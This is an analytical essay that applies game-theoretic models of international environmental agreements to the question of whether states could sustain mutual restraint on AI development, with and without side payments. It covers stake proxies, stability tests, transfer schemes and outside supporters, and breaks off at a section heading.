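Stakes are spread far more evenly if they follow output or population than if they follow compute. States acting alone supply more than half of the restraint that would be best for the world if stakes follow compute, but only a twentieth if stakes follow population, because the country with most of the compute has only 4 per cent of the people. Measuring output at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, cuts the American share to about 15 per cent and the restraint in the second row to about 14 per cent. Disputes over how to count compute change the result far less.

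Of the example's three stake profiles, the mixed one (0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15) is closest to the distribution of world output. It gives 27 units of restraint without an agreement, compared with 22 in the table. No single country outside the three leaders has close to 15 per cent of world output, so under this profile D and E must each represent a large group of countries. Such a group restrains as the example predicts only if its members act as a single country, which they usually do not.

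Revenue from AI is another possible proxy. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a bigger gap than the one between the two countries' compute. The gap in private investment is even larger. The AI Index counts $285 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, although Heffernan notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. But both figures are poor measures of the stake, because they indicate what a country earns, or hopes to earn, from developing AI. The country would give up that income by restraining development, so it belongs on the cost side of the payoff function.

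### What governments themselves think is at stake

The model uses the stake that a government perceives, but most official statements concern something else. Stanford HAI reports that more countries, especially poorer ones, are adopting formal AI strategies and that more governments want their own AI capacity. The 117 policy and regulatory documents that Liu and Turobov compared tend to name end products, such as language models, and capital investment. Such strategies are better evidence of what a government hopes to gain than of what it fears.

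Opinion surveys are a closer measure, at least of what voters think. According to the AI Index, 52 per cent of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that AI products and services made them nervous, and 59 per cent said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Concern rose fastest in India, by 14 percentage points in a year. But people's nervousness about AI products doesn't mean they expect a catastrophe, and governments don't always follow their voters. Stanford HAI finds that US federal policy shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI laws.

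The perceptions of a few governments affect total restraint far more than those of the rest. In the output row of the table, the United States supplies about 19 of the 22 units of restraint. If its government valued restraint half as much, the total would fall by more than 9 units, compared with about 0.03 if India's government did. A state's concern affects total restraint in proportion to its capacity, so a rise in concern spread evenly over the world would have nearly all its effect through the United States. Outside an agreement, countries that are worried but have no compute can contribute almost nothing.

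### More to offer or more to give up

So far, more compute has meant a higher capacity, because a country with many AI projects can first drop the ones it values least.

An official in the leading country would more likely say that more compute means more to give up. The formula already accounts for part of this objection. In the five-state example, if A and E each cut their AI development by a fifth, A cuts 15 units at a cost of 1.5 and E cuts 0.4 units at a cost of 0.04, so A's cost is 37.5 times E's. If each cut one unit instead, E's cost would be 37.5 times A's. Whether the leader's cost looks high or low therefore depends on whether the agreement asks for equal proportions or equal amounts.

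The formula assumes that the leader's projects are not worth more per unit of compute. But being first might bring profits or military advantages that the same compute would not bring to a follower. Suppose that A therefore loses five times as much from each further unit of restraint. Its capacity falls from 75 to 15, the same as B's, although it still has five times B's compute. The best total restraint for the world falls from 100 to 40. With the mixed stakes, states acting alone restrain by a total of 9.25 units instead of 27.25, and A's share drops from 83 to 49 per cent. An analyst who thinks that being first is worth this much should replace 75 with a much smaller number, and the example then has no dominant state.

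The evidence does not settle which reading is right. One point in favor of the first is that much compute is used for work that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, and much of what Google and Meta own runs advertising, recommendations and search. A country with a large stock of chips can move them from a risky training run to such ordinary work, so it need not lose their whole value. This is easier while chips are scarce, because other customers are waiting for them.

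Revenue also looks roughly proportional to compute. Chinese companies have about a tenth of the American revenue in Epoch's comparison, and China has about a seventh of American compute. This check is crude because the revenue figures cover eight companies and the compute figures cover whole countries, but it gives no sign that American companies earn five times as much per unit of compute as Chinese ones.

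Any large premium would therefore have to come from the strategic value of being ahead. The premium would not be fixed per unit of compute, because a lead is worth more when rivals are close and less when they also slow down. In the payoff function, however, what a state loses by restraining itself depends only on how much it restrains.

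## Testing whether members stay without payments

Once each state has a stake and a capacity, an analyst can test any proposed group one member at a time. A member stays if

2 × (the other members' capacity ÷ its own) ≥ (the other members' stakes ÷ its own)²

Finus and McGinty derive this condition from the payoff function above. The parameters b and c drop out, as do the stakes and capacities of every state outside the group, so whether three given members would stay doesn't depend on how many other states there are.

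### What a state loses and saves by leaving

Suppose A and B have signed an agreement in the five-state example with equal stakes of 0.2, so that A restrains by 30 units and B by 6. If A leaves, B stops counting A's interests and cuts its restraint from 6 units to 3. Each lost unit was worth 0.2 to A, so A loses 0.6 from B's cut.

A also drops from 30 units to 15. The 15 units it gives up were worth 0.2 each to A but cost it between 0.2 and 0.4 each, or 0.3 on average, so dropping them saves A a net 1.5. Overall, A gains 0.9 by leaving.

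The same steps work for any member of any group. When b and c are 1:

- Leaving loses the state an amount equal to the others' capacity × its own stake². The others cut back in proportion to the stake of the state that left, and the state values each lost unit at that same stake, so the stake counts twice.
- Leaving saves the state an amount equal to its own capacity × the others' stakes² ÷ 2. The others' stakes determine both how many extra units the agreement asks of the state and how far their cost exceeds what they are worth to it.

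A state stays if it would lose at least as much by leaving as it would save. Dividing both amounts by the state's own capacity and the square of its own stake, then doubling them, gives the test.

B passes easily in the same pair. If it left, A would drop from 30 units to 15. B would lose 3 from that drop and save only 0.3. For identical states, the test reduces to 2 × (members − 1) ≥ (members − 1)², which gives the familiar limit of three members.

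### Why inequality seemed to shrink agreements

Most researchers in this field long believed that, without payments, unequal states would form smaller agreements than identical ones. They reasoned that a group that maximizes its joint payoff divides the gains unevenly, and the members who get the least will leave. Finus and McGinty call this belief a kind of folk theorem, because people repeated it without proof.

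The test confirms the belief when states differ in only one respect. If three members have equal stakes, each stays only if its capacity is no larger than the average of the other two, so all three stay only if their capacities are equal. If they have equal capacities but unequal stakes, each stays only if its stake is at least the average of the other two, so all three stay only if their stakes are equal. Three identical states only just meet these conditions, so any difference in capacity or stakes alone makes at least one of them leave.

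Three identical states can still sustain an agreement when other states differ from them, but an outsider may make it unstable by joining. If the outsider has the same stake as the members, it wants to join when its capacity is two thirds of theirs or less. If it has the same capacity, it wants to join when its stake is at least 1.22 times theirs. The agreement then has four members, which is too many, and one of them leaves.

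Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza reach a more pessimistic result with a model in which damage grows faster than pollution. The model has two kinds of countries, which gain equally from emitting but suffer differently from pollution. No agreement with more than two members holds. A pair with one country of each kind holds only if the two kinds are almost alike. As the difference grows, the only pair that holds is between two countries of the kind that suffers more.

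Sometimes not even two countries can sustain an agreement. In one numerical example, when all ten countries are of the less sensitive kind, two of them would sustain an agreement, but if five of the ten become 2.2 times as sensitive, no agreement survives. Total emissions still fall from 66.7 to 60 because the more sensitive countries pollute less on their own, so whether an agreement exists is a poor guide to how much states restrain themselves.

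The linear payoff function predicts an agreement of three sensitive countries in the same world. The difference comes from leakage, which occurs in the model of Diamantoudi and colleagues but not with the linear function. In both models, differences in stakes alone never produce a larger agreement than identical states would form. Larger agreements need states that differ in both stake and capacity.

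### Large groups that hold

Pavlova and de Zeeuw let countries differ in both stake and capacity, and found large agreements that hold without payments. But these agreements have to include countries with a small stake and a small capacity. Such a country stays because it would save almost nothing by leaving, but its membership also adds little. They conclude that, without payments, a small agreement among countries that add a lot is always better than a large one among countries that add little.

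Finus and McGinty object that a model with only two kinds of country limits how unequal the countries can be. In their ten-country example, two countries have stakes of 0.43 and 0.41 and together hold 99.7 per cent of all capacity, while the other eight have stakes of 0.02 each. All ten sign and none wants to leave.

The larger giant barely passes the test, with 1.83 on the left side and 1.76 on the right. Each small state passes comfortably. If one left, the giants would stop counting its 2 per cent stake and would cut their restraint by 2 per cent of their capacity. The small state would lose twice as much from this cut as it saved by leaving. Full cooperation raises the world's restraint to almost 2.4 times its level when states act alone, and the world's payoff to 1.5 times.

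That is a real gain, but most of it comes from the two largest states. The table shows what the same ten states achieve in three situations, as a percentage of what full cooperation would achieve. The middle row follows from their parameters.

| Who signs | Restraint | World payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 | 66 |
| The two giants | 84 | 97 |
| All ten | 100 | 100 |

The two giants alone would achieve about nine tenths of the possible gain in payoff. The eight small states add only the last 3 points, mainly by leading the giants to do more for their sake. On this reading, the example is closer to Pavlova and de Zeeuw's finding than it first appears.

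Finus and McGinty also stress that the gain is enormous compared with the gain for ten identical states. Much of that difference again comes from how they set the cost parameters, which gives their unequal world almost 200 times the capacity of the equal one. Relative to what states do alone, the unequal world has less to gain, since full cooperation would raise restraint 2.4 times there and tenfold among ten identical states. By the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2019, they had changed its subtitle from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!"

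### How much two giants must care

The rule behind the ten-state example follows from supposing that two states of equal size have nearly all the capacity. For each of them, the others' capacity divided by its own is about 1, so the left side of the test is about 2. The other members' combined stakes can then be at most √2, or about 1.41, times that state's own. In an agreement of the whole world, each of the two must therefore hold at least 1/2.41, or 41.4 per cent, of all stakes, so together they need about 83 per cent.

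Any number of small states can hold the remaining 17 per cent of the stakes, provided they have almost no capacity. A state with 2 per cent of the stakes would leave a worldwide agreement if it had more than about 0.08 per cent of the capacity. India, with an estimated 1.6 per cent of the world's compute, would need about 8 per cent of the stakes to stay.

To stay, three equal giants would between them need all the stakes in the world, and four would need 116 per cent, which is impossible. A single giant stays only if nearly all the benefit is its own, because the more of the capacity one state has, the less the others can withdraw if it leaves.

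The five-state example falls between these cases. A, which has 75 per cent of the capacity, would need at least 55 per cent of the stakes to stay in an agreement of all five states. B would need 23 per cent, C 14, D 11 and E 9. These minimums add up to 112 per cent, so no distribution of stakes could make all five stay without payments.

Real stakes are much less concentrated than the two-giant rule requires. If stakes follow world output, the United States and China together have about 43 per cent of them. Two equal giants with that share could keep only partners whose combined stakes were at most another 9 per cent of the world total. That is enough for a handful of small countries, but not for the EU, whose share of output is 18 per cent.

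### The five-state example

The table applies the test to every possible group in the five-state example. The last two columns show how much restraint a stable group adds and how far states acting alone fall short of the best total for the world.

| Stakes | Groups that no member would leave | Groups that also attract no outsider | Restraint added | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | C–D, D–E | D–E | 1.0 | 80 |
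| Proportional to capacity | C–D, D–E | none | 0 | 41.1 |
| Mixed | C–D, C–E, D–E | C–E, D–E | 1.15 or 0.75 | 72.75 |

With equal stakes, only D and E form a stable group. They have 5 per cent of the world's capacity, and their agreement raises total restraint from 20 units to 21. C and D would also stay together, but E would gain by joining them, and C would then leave.

No group includes A because the other four states together have only a third of its capacity. The left side of A's test can never exceed 0.67, so A stays only if its partners' stakes add up to less than 82 per cent of its own. If all states have equal stakes, A would not stay even with one partner.

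With proportional stakes, the followers leave. A would stay in any group, because it gets most of the benefit and the others add a little. But under the test, a member now stays only if it has at least a third of the group's total capacity, and no other member of a group with A comes near that. B knows that A will restrain by 56 units on its own. If B signed, A would restrain by 11 more units, but B would have to restrain by 13.5 units instead of 2.25. Olson described this pattern, in which small members leave the work to a large one.

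C–D and D–E pass the first half of the test under proportional stakes, but a larger state always wants to join, and the small members then leave. The C–D agreement would hold if it could exclude newcomers, but it would add only 0.3 units to a total of almost 59.

Under the mixed stakes, A would narrowly choose to leave a group with B, since the left side of its test is 0.40 and the right side is 0.44. The groups that hold are C–E and D–E. C and D would stay together, but E would again want to join them, and then both C and D would prefer to leave. Stable groups add at most 1.15 units, less than 2 per cent of the shortfall.

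### An agreement between the two leaders

The mixed profile only just fails, and A and B could hold an agreement between themselves if A's stake were between about 1.6 and 3.2 times B's. A has five times B's capacity, so the left side of A's test is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. A therefore stays if B's stake is at most √0.4, or 0.63, of its own, which gives the lower limit. The left side of B's test is 10, so B stays if A's stake is at most √10, or 3.2, times its own.

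Both therefore stay only if A's stake is between 1.6 and 3.2 times B's. Below that range, A leaves because its work would mostly benefit B. Above it, B leaves because A would do so much alone.

For any pair, the leader's stake has to be between √(r/2) and √(2r) times the follower's, where r is the ratio of their capacities. The upper limit is always twice the lower one. The leader needs the larger stake, but the ratio of stakes has to be much smaller than the ratio of capacities. If the United States has 72 per cent of compute and China has 10 per cent, the US stake has to be 1.9 to 3.8 times China's. American output is about 1.5 times Chinese output, so the United States would leave if stakes were proportional to output. If stakes were proportional to compute, the ratio would be 7.2 and China would leave. The first result is sensitive to China's share of compute. If smuggled chips bring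 that share to 16 per cent, the lower limit falls to 1.5 and the agreement just holds.

If the stakes are 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.133 for each of the others, A's stake is twice B's, so both stay. The agreement raises the world's restraint from 34 units to 55 and delivers about half of the payoff gain that full cooperation would bring. This is the most that two unequal leaders have achieved without payments in any case so far.

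C now gains 0.7 by joining. It has to do 3.7 units of restraint instead of 0.7, but A and B start counting its interests and do 12 more units between them. With C inside, the left side of A's test rises only from 0.40 to 0.53, while the right side rises from 0.25 to 0.69. A therefore leaves, and total restraint falls to 37 units, barely more than with no agreement. The same would happen if D or E joined instead of C.

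Under these stakes, only the group of D and E passes both tests. The agreement between the leaders, A and B, fails because small states want to join, since the leaders would then work for them while the small states gave up little. A and B would need at least 71 per cent of the world's stakes for no outsider to gain by joining them.

C's decision to join is shortsighted, however. Its payoff is 7.3 while A and B have an agreement without it, and would fall to 4.7 if C joined and A then left. The test for outsiders assumes that C expects A to stay. If C works out that A will leave, it stays out and the agreement between the leaders survives. The leaders could also refuse new members, and they would have a reason to, since C's joining makes A worse off even before A decides whether to leave.

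### Punishing defectors instead of paying members

In all these cases, states choose their restraint once. If they choose again every year, they can also punish violations. In the repeated games that Fujita and Takashima (2016) review in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, a country that breaks the agreement gains for one period, and the others then stop their own restraint for a while. If countries care enough about the future, the threat of this can keep them all in the agreement.

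A threat to stop cooperating forever is as hard to believe as the threat to disband after one exit, because all countries would be better off if they forgave the defector and started again. Economists therefore look for agreements in which the other countries would rather punish a defector than renegotiate, and call these agreements renegotiation-proof.

One solution, which Fujita and Takashima trace to a 2008 paper by Froyn and Hovi, is to limit how many countries punish. Suppose each country chooses whether to restrain itself, and that restraint takes 3.5 from that country but gives 1 to every country, including itself. A country that defects for a year gains 2.5. The next year it resumes its restraint while some of the others suspend theirs for the year, and it loses 1 for each country that does.

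Two punishers are too few, because the defector loses only 2. Three are enough if the defector cares nearly as much about next year as about this one. Each of the three saves 3.5 by withholding cooperation for the year and loses 3 because all three do, so they prefer punishing to forgiving. With four punishers, each would still save 3.5 but lose 4, so they would rather forgive. Three is the right number whether the agreement has ten members or two hundred, because it depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit.

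*International environmental agreements between asymmetric countries* (Takashima, 2018) extends the idea to two kinds of country that differ in what they gain from emitting and in the damage they suffer. An agreement of all countries can hold without payments if they choose the number of punishers flexibly after each defection. That number depends on how the benefit-cost ratios of the two kinds compare, not on how many countries of each kind there are.

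In a world with one dominant state, A, the others' ability to withdraw restraint limits this method. With equal stakes, A gets a payoff of −17.5 under full cooperation, but it would get 1.5 if it left and the other four never restrained again, so no threat to withdraw restraint can keep it in. Even under that threat, A would accept full cooperation only if it had at least 45 per cent of the stakes, which it has in the proportional profile but not in the other two.

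A less ambitious agreement might still work. Fujita and Takashima report Barrett's finding that countries can sustain full participation if each does less than would be best for the world. In the five-state example with equal stakes, suppose B, C, D and E restrain up to their combined capacity of 25 units and threaten to go back to acting alone if A cheats. A would then accept up to about 39 units of restraint instead of 75. Total restraint would be 64 units, compared with 20 without an agreement and 21 with the stable pair. The 64 units are an upper limit, because all five would be tempted to renegotiate after a defection.

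Fujita and Takashima add that most of these models assume that one year's pollution has no effect on the next. A later study by Kratzsch and colleagues let greenhouse gases accumulate and found that broad participation was still possible. But the usual assumption fits AI badly, because a state that trains a dangerous model during a year of defection still has the model when it resumes restraint.

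## Testing whether payments can hold a larger group

If a member of an agreement would rather leave because it provides most of the restraint, the others can pay it to stay, either in money or in kind, for example with chips or market access. With equal stakes in the five-state example, no group that includes A holds without payments. The table shows what would happen if A, B and C signed anyway. A payoff of 1 is what one unit of restraint is worth to the whole world.

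| State | Payoff in the agreement | Payoff if it left | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.9 | 3.3 | −5.2 |
| B | 8.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| C | 10.7 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| All three | 17.7 | 17.7 | 0 |

A stays if it receives at least 5.2. B can pay up to 2.0 before it would rather leave, and C up to 3.2, so together they can just cover A's payment. The agreement then raises the world's restraint from 20 units to 58, compared with 21 under D and E, the only stable group without payments.

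The last figure in the table is the surplus, the group's total payoff minus the sum of its members' free-rider payoffs. If the surplus is negative, no payments among the members can keep them all in, because at least one would get less than by leaving. If it is zero or more, some set of payments will work. Eyckmans and Finus (2004), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call such a group potentially internally stable.

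### The surplus formula

For the payoff function used so far, Finus and McGinty derive an exact formula. In units of b²/c, it comes to this:

surplus = the sum, over all members, of capacity × [the other members' squared stakes, added up − ½ × (the other members' stakes, added up)²]

The formula follows from the test for a single member. It is what each member would lose by leaving minus what that member would save, summed over all members, with the terms grouped by each member's capacity.

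In the group of A, B and C, the bracket for A's capacity has two parts. If B left, A would stop working for B, and B would lose 75 × 0.2². C would lose the same amount if it left. B and C would pay up to these amounts to avoid the losses, which give the first part of the bracket, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The second part is what A would save by no longer working for B and C, which is half of 0.4², also 0.08. The two parts cancel, so the bracket is zero, as are the brackets for B and C.

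Eyckmans and Finus show that when members divide the surplus by this formula, an outsider gains by joining only if the enlarged group would still have a surplus. An analyst therefore needs to check only whether the group has a surplus and whether adding any one outsider would make it negative.

Two members always have a surplus, because each bracket then contains a single stake, and the square of a stake is larger than half that square. For three members, the formula reduces to half of each member's capacity times the squared difference between the other two members' stakes, summed over the three members. That can't be negative, so any three states can hold an agreement with payments, and a pair will always attract a third member (assuming, as before, that an indifferent state joins).

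Payments also never reduce what the best stable agreement achieves, according to Finus and McGinty. Every group that holds without payments still holds with them. If payments lead an outsider to join, the larger group also holds and restrains more.

### Why unequal stakes help and unequal capacity does not

If all members have equal stakes, every bracket is the same, so the members' capacities cannot change the sign of the surplus. The surplus is zero with three members. In the five-state example, each bracket is 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.06 with four members and −0.16 with five, so the surplus is negative. With equal stakes, exactly three states can hold an agreement, whether one of them has 20 per cent of the world's compute or 99 per cent.

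As Finus and McGinty explain, states with equal stakes already divide the work at the lowest total cost without an agreement, even when their costs differ widely. If every stake is 0.2, each state adds restraint until the last unit costs it 0.2, however much capacity it has. An agreement can then only raise total restraint, which benefits outsiders as much as members.

If stakes differ, the last unit costs more in some states than in others. With proportional stakes, A's last unit costs 0.75 and E's costs 0.02, so an agreement can get its next units from E and the other followers at a fraction of A's cost. Only members can share in this saving, which gives them a reason to stay.

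Capacity still affects how much the three members achieve. Colmer simulated seven nations with equal stakes and made their costs more and more unequal. With payments, the largest stable agreement always had three members. But the share of the possible gain in payoff that it achieved rose from 24 to 46 per cent, because the three nations with the lowest costs held more and more of the world's capacity. Without payments, only the two nations with the highest costs stayed together, and the share they achieved fell to 2 per cent.

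### How concentrated the stakes must be

A larger group holds only if a few members have most of the stakes. If all members have the same capacity, Finus and McGinty's condition is that the sum of the members' squared shares of the group's stakes must be at least (m − 2)/(2m − 3), where m is the number of members. This sum is the Herfindahl index, applied to stakes instead of compute.

The threshold is 0.33 for three members, which any group of three meets. It rises to 0.40 for four, 0.43 for five and 0.47 for ten, and approaches one half as the group grows. A group of any size therefore qualifies if one member has at least 71 per cent of the group's stakes, since 0.71² is about one half, or if two members split nearly all the stakes equally. If three members split them equally, the index is only about a third, which is too low for a fourth state to join.

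Capacities are rarely equal, but with some distributions of stakes, an agreement of all states holds whatever the capacities are. It holds if the squares of the states' shares of the total stake add up to at least one half and no state's share is more than two thirds. Finus and McGinty give the example of two states with shares of 0.65 and 0.30.

The proportional profile breaks the second part of this rule, since A has a stake of 0.75. A's bracket is slightly negative because the other states' stakes are too small and too similar to offset what A does for them. The other four states' brackets are positive and outweigh it. With those four states' relative sizes unchanged, the agreement of all five would fail only if A had more than about 97 per cent of the capacity.

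Finus and McGinty expect payments to achieve most when the states with the largest stakes have the least capacity. The five-state example is consistent with this. If A and E swap their proportional stakes, so that E has 0.75 and A has 0.02, the world restrains by less than 6 units without an agreement. With payments, an agreement among all five states holds, and they restrain by 100 units with a surplus of 12.2. E would pay for nearly all of it, at a price of at least 43.

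That is the strongest case for payments, but it needs a single government with three quarters of the world's stake and almost no compute. If stakes follow population, countries with little compute have most of the world's stake, but it is spread too evenly among them for a large group to hold.

### Who pays whom

The surplus formula gives different groups, and reverses the direction of payment, as the stakes in the five-state example change.

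| Stakes | Group that holds with payments | Who pays | Least that must change hands | Surplus left over | Restraint without an agreement | Restraint with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A, B, C | B and C pay A | 5.2 | 0 | 20 | 58 |
| Mixed | A, B, C | B and C pay A | 4.2 | 0.1 | 27.25 | 67.25 |
| Proportional | all five | A pays B, C, D and E | 7.8 | 3.95 | 58.9 | 100 |

With equal stakes, any three states could sustain an agreement, and A, B and C have the most capacity. Their agreement captures 71 per cent of the payoff that full cooperation would add. C pays more than B, although it has a third of B's capacity, because it gives up less by signing and so has more to lose by leaving. A, the leader, gains the least, going from 2.5 without any agreement to 3.3, while C goes from 3.9 to 7.5 even after paying.

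Under equal stakes, payments among the members cannot keep all five states in the agreement. A would gain 23 by leaving and B would gain 1.4, while C, D and E could offer only 8.4 together, leaving the group 16 short. With mixed stakes it would be 12.7 short, and every group of four would also fall short.

With proportional stakes, the leader, A, wants the agreement, but the other four would rather let A do the work unless they are paid. A would lose 11.7 by leaving, so it can pay them up to that amount. They need 7.8 in total, of which B needs 3.5, C 2.0, D 1.3 and E 0.9. With these payments, each gets more than it would without any agreement.

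Payments also restore the agreement between the two leaders that broke down when C joined, where the stakes were 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.133 for each of the others. With C included, A needs to receive 0.97 to stay, and B and C can together offer 1.77, so all three stay in the agreement with 0.8 to spare. Total restraint then rises to 70 units instead of falling back to 37.

The surplus left over also determines how much loss and error the agreement can absorb. In the equal case, B and C must hand over everything they gain, so the agreement fails if any of the money is lost in transfer. In the mixed case, it fails if more than about 2 per cent is lost. With proportional stakes, A could lose a third of what it sends and the others would still stay. The surplus also has to cover mistakes about what each state would get by leaving, and every recipient has an incentive to exaggerate that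 amount.

Under the actual distribution of compute, who pays whom and how much is left over depend on what is used to estimate each state's stake. The United States, China and the EU have 72, 10 and 5 per cent of capacity. If their stakes follow world output, the United States would need 3.40 to stay, and the other two could pay 3.45 (1.26 from China and 2.19 from the EU), leaving less than 0.06. Admitting a fourth state with more than about 0.2 per cent of world output would eliminate that surplus. If stakes follow compute instead, the United States would pay China at least 2.2 and the EU at least 1.5, with 3.3 left over.

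Chips are an awkward form of payment in either case, because a follower that accepts them in return for restraint ends up with more capacity. It would then give up more by staying in the agreement and need a larger payment next time.

### Dividing what is left

Once every member has received its free-rider payoff, the members must still divide the surplus. McGinty proposes doing so according to each member's ratio of benefits to costs. If this ratio is the stake divided by the cost parameter, it equals stake times capacity, which is the amount the state would restrain on its own. With proportional stakes, A would then receive about 96 per cent of the surplus of 3.95.

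Eyckmans and Finus allow any division of the surplus in which no share is negative, and they prove that the choice of division does not affect which groups are stable. Each member already has enough to stay before the surplus is divided, and an outsider gains from even a small share of the enlarged group's surplus, if there is one. Negotiators can therefore favor poorer states, or states that already restrain the most, without losing any members.

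They also show that, among all groups that could hold, the one with the highest world payoff is stable under any such division. This result assumes that outsiders never lose when the agreement grows and that the states involved in a merger do not lose in total. Both assumptions are true of the payoff function used here.

Colmer points out that Weikard (2009) derived the same principle as a condition on rights. Each state has a claim to what it would get outside the agreement, and the agreement can last only if it can meet every claim. The principle does not specify how to divide the rest, and Colmer sees this flexibility as an advantage for policy.

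Earlier studies usually took a rule from cooperative game theory instead. The Nash bargaining solution, with equal weights, gives each member what it would get without an agreement plus an equal share of the group's gain. Chander and Tulkens start from the same point but divide the gain in proportion to stakes. The Shapley value gives each member the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the members could join. These rules don't account for how much a member would get by leaving while the others stay, so a group can break up under them even if another way of dividing the gain would have held it together.

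Payments hold a larger group in the five-state example with proportional stakes. The table shows what each state would get from full cooperation under three ways of dividing the total payoff of 50.

| State | Payoff if it left | Nash bargaining, equal weights | Chander and Tulkens | Free-rider payoff plus an equal share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.8 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 26.6 |
| B | 11.0 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
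| C | 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| D | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| E | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Under Nash bargaining, A would leave because too much of the gain goes to small states that need little to stay. Under Chander and Tulkens's rule, A gets far more than it needs to stay, and the other four would leave. The rule still meets their own standard, because they assume that cooperation ends if any state leaves, and every state does better under the rule than with no agreement.

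Colmer found the same problem in an invented example with five nations. Under the Shapley value, no group was stable. Under Nash bargaining with equal weights, one group of three was stable and achieved 30 per cent of the possible gain in payoff. Under the rule of Chander and Tulkens, two groups were stable, and the better one achieved 49 per cent. When every member first received its free-rider payoff, a group of four was stable and achieved 76 per cent.

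With Colmer's parameters, Nash bargaining could not keep the group of four together. The nation with the largest stake also had the steepest costs, so it would gain a lot by leaving the work to the other three. It would have received 521 inside the group and 639 outside. The nation with the smallest stake would have received 208 inside, about twice the 103 it could get by leaving. Moving part of that nation's surplus and a little from the other two to the first nation would have kept all four in.

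Eyckmans and Finus (2009) give a similar example with four players in a revised version of their paper. Neither the Shapley value nor Nash bargaining with equal weights produces a stable group, but Nash bargaining with unequal weights does. A researcher who wants to know which groups could hold should therefore start from the surplus rather than a division rule, because the answer may otherwise depend on the rule.

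All of this assumes that governments calculate as they do in the model. *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) tested an optimal allocation rule in a laboratory experiment. Experiments without such a rule give some reason for caution about participation. As the theory predicts, only a few players joined in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* when the rules made members act fully in their joint interest. This supports the model's account of free riding but does not show that payments would overcome it among governments.

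### Can the willing buy the reluctant?

Before economists had a division rule designed to secure participation, they asked whether states could buy it. Finus and McGinty list Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) among the studies that borrowed a division rule from cooperative game theory. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes-Albero and Rubio, 2010) considers two types of country, which differ either in the cost of cutting emissions or in the damage they suffer.

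According to the summary of *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024), differences in damage changed which countries signed, but differences in cost alone did not, even with payments. The more the two types of country differed, the larger the agreement became, provided that it included only one or two of the countries with the most to gain. The concentration rule explains this condition, because one or two large stakes can keep the index near or above one half as small members join, but three cannot.

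The payments in this case go from the few countries that care most to the many that care less. With AI, such payments could buy restraint only from states that have frontier development to restrain. Paying many countries that have almost none would enlarge the agreement but do little to reduce the danger.

Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza give a more general reason for doubt in a second paper from 2018, *Stability with Transfers among Countries*. They again assume that damage grows faster than pollution. Payments enlarged the agreements, and more so when the two types of country were very different. But the stable agreements contained at most two of the countries that suffer most, and the additional members were all countries that suffer little. Emissions fell only slightly, and welfare hardly improved. Countries that suffer a lot still preferred to let others of their own type pay.

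The five-state example is also less encouraging if additional restraint is worth less the more there already is. With the figures from the earlier discussion of leakage and all states choosing at the same time, the surplus of A, B and C is −0.52 with equal stakes and −0.49 with mixed stakes. Payments can therefore no longer hold the three together, but A and B alone can still hold an agreement if B pays A.

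The agreement of all five under proportional stakes still holds, but its surplus is only about 1.1 out of a total payoff of 25. The result for three states with similar stakes thus depends on every unit of restraint being worth the same, while the result for one dominant stake does not. If stopping the worst few AI projects would remove most of the danger, followers may not be able to pay the leader within a group of three.

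Some governments may also think the world could have too much restraint. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2023) models a good that helps some states and harms others, depending on how much of it there is. In the model, all states stay in one agreement unless they are identical or almost identical, mainly because the agreement keeps them from wasting resources by pushing in opposite directions. This is a different reason for a large agreement, and it applies only if states would otherwise compete in this way.

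### Payments from outsiders

The payments discussed so far all come from inside the agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that outsiders could pay instead. If some states commit to paying while staying out, all the others may sign. Later studies call the paying states supporters. Li and colleagues report that Li and Fujita (2021) applied this idea to strongly unequal countries and found payments from outside more effective than payments among members.

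Li and colleagues add a rule about how many supporters the scheme needs. Their four-stage game includes developing countries, which gain less from cutting emissions but can cut them more cheaply, and developed countries, which gain more but pay more to cut them.

1. The developed countries vote on a minimum number of supporters. The vote must be unanimous.
2. Each developed country decides whether to be a supporter. If too few volunteer, nobody pays anything.
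3. The remaining countries decide whether to join the agreement.
4. Members choose the restraint that maximizes their joint payoff, everyone else acts alone, and the supporters pay each member just enough to stay.

The number of supporters ends up equal to the minimum, and every other country signs. The rule works because there are no supporters to spare. If one withdrew, the payments would stop and the large agreement would collapse, so each supporter weighs its cost against the loss of the whole scheme, not just of its own contribution.

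The paper's calculations suggest that about a third of all countries must be supporters if all countries benefit equally. The number falls as the developing countries' benefits shrink, because an agreement among countries that care little about each other's benefits requires less of its members and is easier to hold together. With 20 developing and 16 developed countries, the number drops from about 12 to about 6 if a developing country benefits a tenth as much as a developed one. The supporters always gain the least from the scheme.

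Whether outside payments can hold an agreement together depends on what the outside states expect to happen if they refuse to pay. In the five-state example with equal stakes, A, B, C and D would be 5.9 short of holding an agreement without help from E, which stays outside. If E expected no agreement otherwise, it would pay the 5.9, because the four-state agreement would bring it 11.8. But A, B and C can hold an agreement by paying each other, and E would benefit from that without paying. Adding D would bring E only another 4.2, so E would not pay 5.9 for it.

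Supporters also have to keep their promise to pay. Li and colleagues argue that developed countries would do so to protect their reputations, and that this is more realistic than expecting every country to commit to restraint. They acknowledge that leakage would make the scheme harder to sustain, because staying outside is more attractive to a state that can also cut back its own efforts.

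## Choosing among the groups that would hold

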